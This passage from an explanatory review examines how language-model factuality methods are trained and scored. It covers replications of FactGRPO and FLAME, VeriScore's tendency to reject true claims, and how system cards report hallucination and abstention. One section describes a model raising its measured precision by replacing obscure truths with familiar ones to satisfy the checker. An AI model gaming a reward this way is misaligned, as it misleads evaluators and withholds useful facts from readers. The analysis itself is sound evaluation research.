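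The common test used less training than the original papers, and FactGRPO had the largest cut. Its run lasted 400 steps, about 11% of the published number. The run also trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to the model, whereas Chen and colleagues trained the whole model.

The average reward in that run rose from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80, while single batches varied by as much as 0.9. The model had barely begun to learn what the reward encourages, so the run can't show whether a higher reward brings more truthful answers. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the run covered only a tenth of the training and doesn't test the method itself. They leave this qualification out of their abstract, where they write only that no method significantly outperformed the base model.

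Other methods lost parts that may matter:

- FLAME is meant to train a model on its own answers, but in the common test Llama 3.1 8B trained on answers from people and from the much larger Llama 2 70B.
- FAITH ran without its final stage, which corrects answers using retrieved documents. The full system gained about ten points of precision in the original paper, and the version without that stage gained 1.2.
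- FactAlign's retraining in the original setting left out general training data that the original paper had found important.

The researchers trained each method only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. They asked all five groups about differences between the papers and the released code, but only the FAITH group replied. Some of the failures may therefore be due to missing information, although it is also a flaw in a method if outsiders can't rebuild it from its paper and code.

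The original evidence still supports some narrower conclusions. The released FactAlign model beat its base by 2.7 points of F1@100 with web search as evidence and by 3.1 with Wikipedia, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single source. FLAME beat ordinary preference training by 2.6 points on biographies, about half the published advantage. Chen and colleagues' much larger gains in precision haven't been tested at full length and were measured only by an automatic checker. The study doesn't cover rubrics, binary RAR or rewards for stated confidence, so it isn't evidence against them.

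### Scores that change when the model does not

Choices made in testing can change the scores by more than any of these methods did, so if someone repeated FactGRPO at full length and precision rose again, the result would be weaker evidence than it seems. Chen and colleagues reported 25.9% precision on biographies for Llama 3.1 8B before training. Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8% for the same model, on the same kind of request and with the same checker.

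One such choice is whether to count irrelevant claims. Removing them lowered precision by 4–7 percentage points on biographies and by 11–15 points on Alpaca-Fact, for every model that answered at length. These figures are upper bounds, because the language model that labelled relevance removed too many claims. Two people checked a sample of its decisions. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

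Recall depends on K, which VeriScore sets to a median across the models being compared, so a model's F1@K depends on which other models are included. With one set of models, K for biographies was 29 and the base model's F1@K was 0.33. When the set included five versions of FAITH, their very short answers lowered K to 5, and the same biographies from the base model scored 0.44. Adding just one more FactGRPO run to the set raised K from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's one significant gain disappeared.

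The evidence used to check claims makes a bigger difference. The researchers rechecked the biography claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, and from 35.1% to 14.0% for the base model. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from just below the base model to above it, and FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant. The finding that training brought almost no improvement therefore depends partly on the source used to check the claims.

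The list of claims isn't stable either. When VeriScore processed the same answers twice, it extracted an identical list less than half the time. It counted bare song titles as claims, and it gave separate credit for saying that the same woman was "a community leader" and "an community leader". The score also depends on how answers with no claims are treated. FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact was 10.1% when these answers were scored zero and 78.1% when they were left out.

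Grading answers to short questions doesn't require claim extraction, but it still requires a judge. Replacing GPT-4o with gpt-oss-120b as the judge changed up to a third of the verdicts on TruthfulQA and raised the base model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6%. FactGRPO and FAITH showed large losses with either judge.

Some of these problems matter less when two models are compared on the same test, since a strict checker lowers both scores. But training can change which kinds of claims a model makes, and then the checker's errors no longer affect both models equally.

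### A grader that rejects true claims

To find out which way VeriScore errs, two of the researchers judged whether the same search results supported each of 300 claims, without seeing its verdicts. The two agreed on 78% of the claims, which shows how hard the task is even for people. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The other 35% of rejected claims had support that VeriScore missed.

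The base model's average biography has 12.0 claims that VeriScore accepts and 15.6 that it rejects. If the audit's rates apply, the evidence supports about 11.6 of the accepted claims and 5.5 of the rejected ones. That is 62% of all claims, compared with the 43% that VeriScore accepts. VeriScore would then accept only about 68% of supported claims, along with about 3% of unsupported ones. These figures are approximate because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and the calculation leaves out cases where the two people disagreed.

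Rejecting true claims makes a model look less accurate than it is, and if the scores are used as a reward, it also changes what the model learns to say. Under smoothed precision, adding a claim to an answer with 24 of 30 claims accepted raises the expected reward only if the new claim has more than a 77% chance of being accepted. Adding a true claim with only a 68% chance of acceptance therefore lowers the expected reward, even when the model is certain that the claim is true.

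That 68% is an average over well-known and obscure facts. A famous person's birthplace appears in many search results and will nearly always pass, but an obscure fact may appear in none, and then even a perfect reader of the evidence would have to label it unsupported. The audit judged claims only by the evidence shown, so it doesn't count such cases as errors. The 35% therefore understates the full penalty on obscure truths.

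Suppose two biographies each make ten true claims. The claims in the first are well documented, and the checker accepts all ten. The second contains more obscure facts, and the checker accepts only six. Their smoothed precision scores are 0.91 and 0.55, so GRPO reinforces the first and suppresses the second. A model trained this way could raise its measured precision by replacing obscure truths with familiar ones. Some of the published gains may come from this, and a test that uses the same checker as the reward can't measure how much.

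If a grader must err, this is the safer direction, and Kang and colleagues made a similar argument for conservative reward models. But these errors hurt readers who ask about little-known people and subjects, for whom an unusual but true detail may be the most useful part of the answer.

### What developers publish

AI companies test much stronger models, often with web access, and have dealt with some of these problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that uses requests from LongFact and FActScore. To grade an answer, OpenAI's o3 model lists only the claims that are relevant to the request, checks them with a web browser, and marks each as true, false or unsure. Unlike VeriScore, this method leaves out filler and separates inconclusive claims from false ones. GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

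OpenAI ran a second test on requests like those people send to ChatGPT. The share of claims with an error was 65% lower for the reasoning version of GPT-5 than for o3, and the share of answers with at least one major error was 78% lower. Human checkers agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the checkers had missed. That may well be right, but it means OpenAI relies on the grader even where the checkers contradict it.

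OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the same two measures. With browsing, fewer than 1% of claims were wrong in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events. By contrast, VeriScore rejected more than half of the claims in Llama's biographies. The gap is partly because the models are better and the questions easier, and partly because OpenAI counted errors rather than unsupported claims.

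More recent cards use a measure that depends more on answer length. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested the model on conversations in which users had flagged a factual mistake by an earlier model. It reported how often the new answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures and reports substantially fewer errors than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually difficult, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

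The first of these measures marks the whole answer as pass or fail, which, as usual, favors short answers. A model could cut its error rate by more than half just by saying a third as much. The card's discussion of these results doesn't give the number of claims per answer or the share of questions the model declined, so it doesn't show whether Astra became more accurate or more cautious.

The same card corrects for length in its health tests. On HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet a rubric's criteria. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which reduces its score from 68.2 to 64.7. The card reports both scores alongside the average length. The hallucination results need the same treatment, except that the correction should favor longer answers instead of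 penalizing them.

Announcements can be even harder to interpret. Peters reported in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that the company found 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims with GPT-5.5 Instant than with GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions in medicine, law and finance. Fewer false claims could result from greater accuracy, shorter answers or both. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who object that the Astra card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

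Developers report abstention more clearly for short questions. In the GPT-5 card's SimpleQA results, what remains after the right and wrong answers is the share that the model declined:

| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5, small reasoning version | 22% | 26% | 52% |

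The newer small model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, even though it knew no more of the answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining to guess. That is worthwhile, but a reader who saw only the error rates would probably conclude that the model had learned more facts.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had the lowest share of incorrect answers, 12.1%, on a multilingual test that counts "unsure" as a separate outcome. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without web access and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Mythos 5.1 would have looked better than Mythos 5 if judged only by accuracy, and clearly worse if judged only by error rate.
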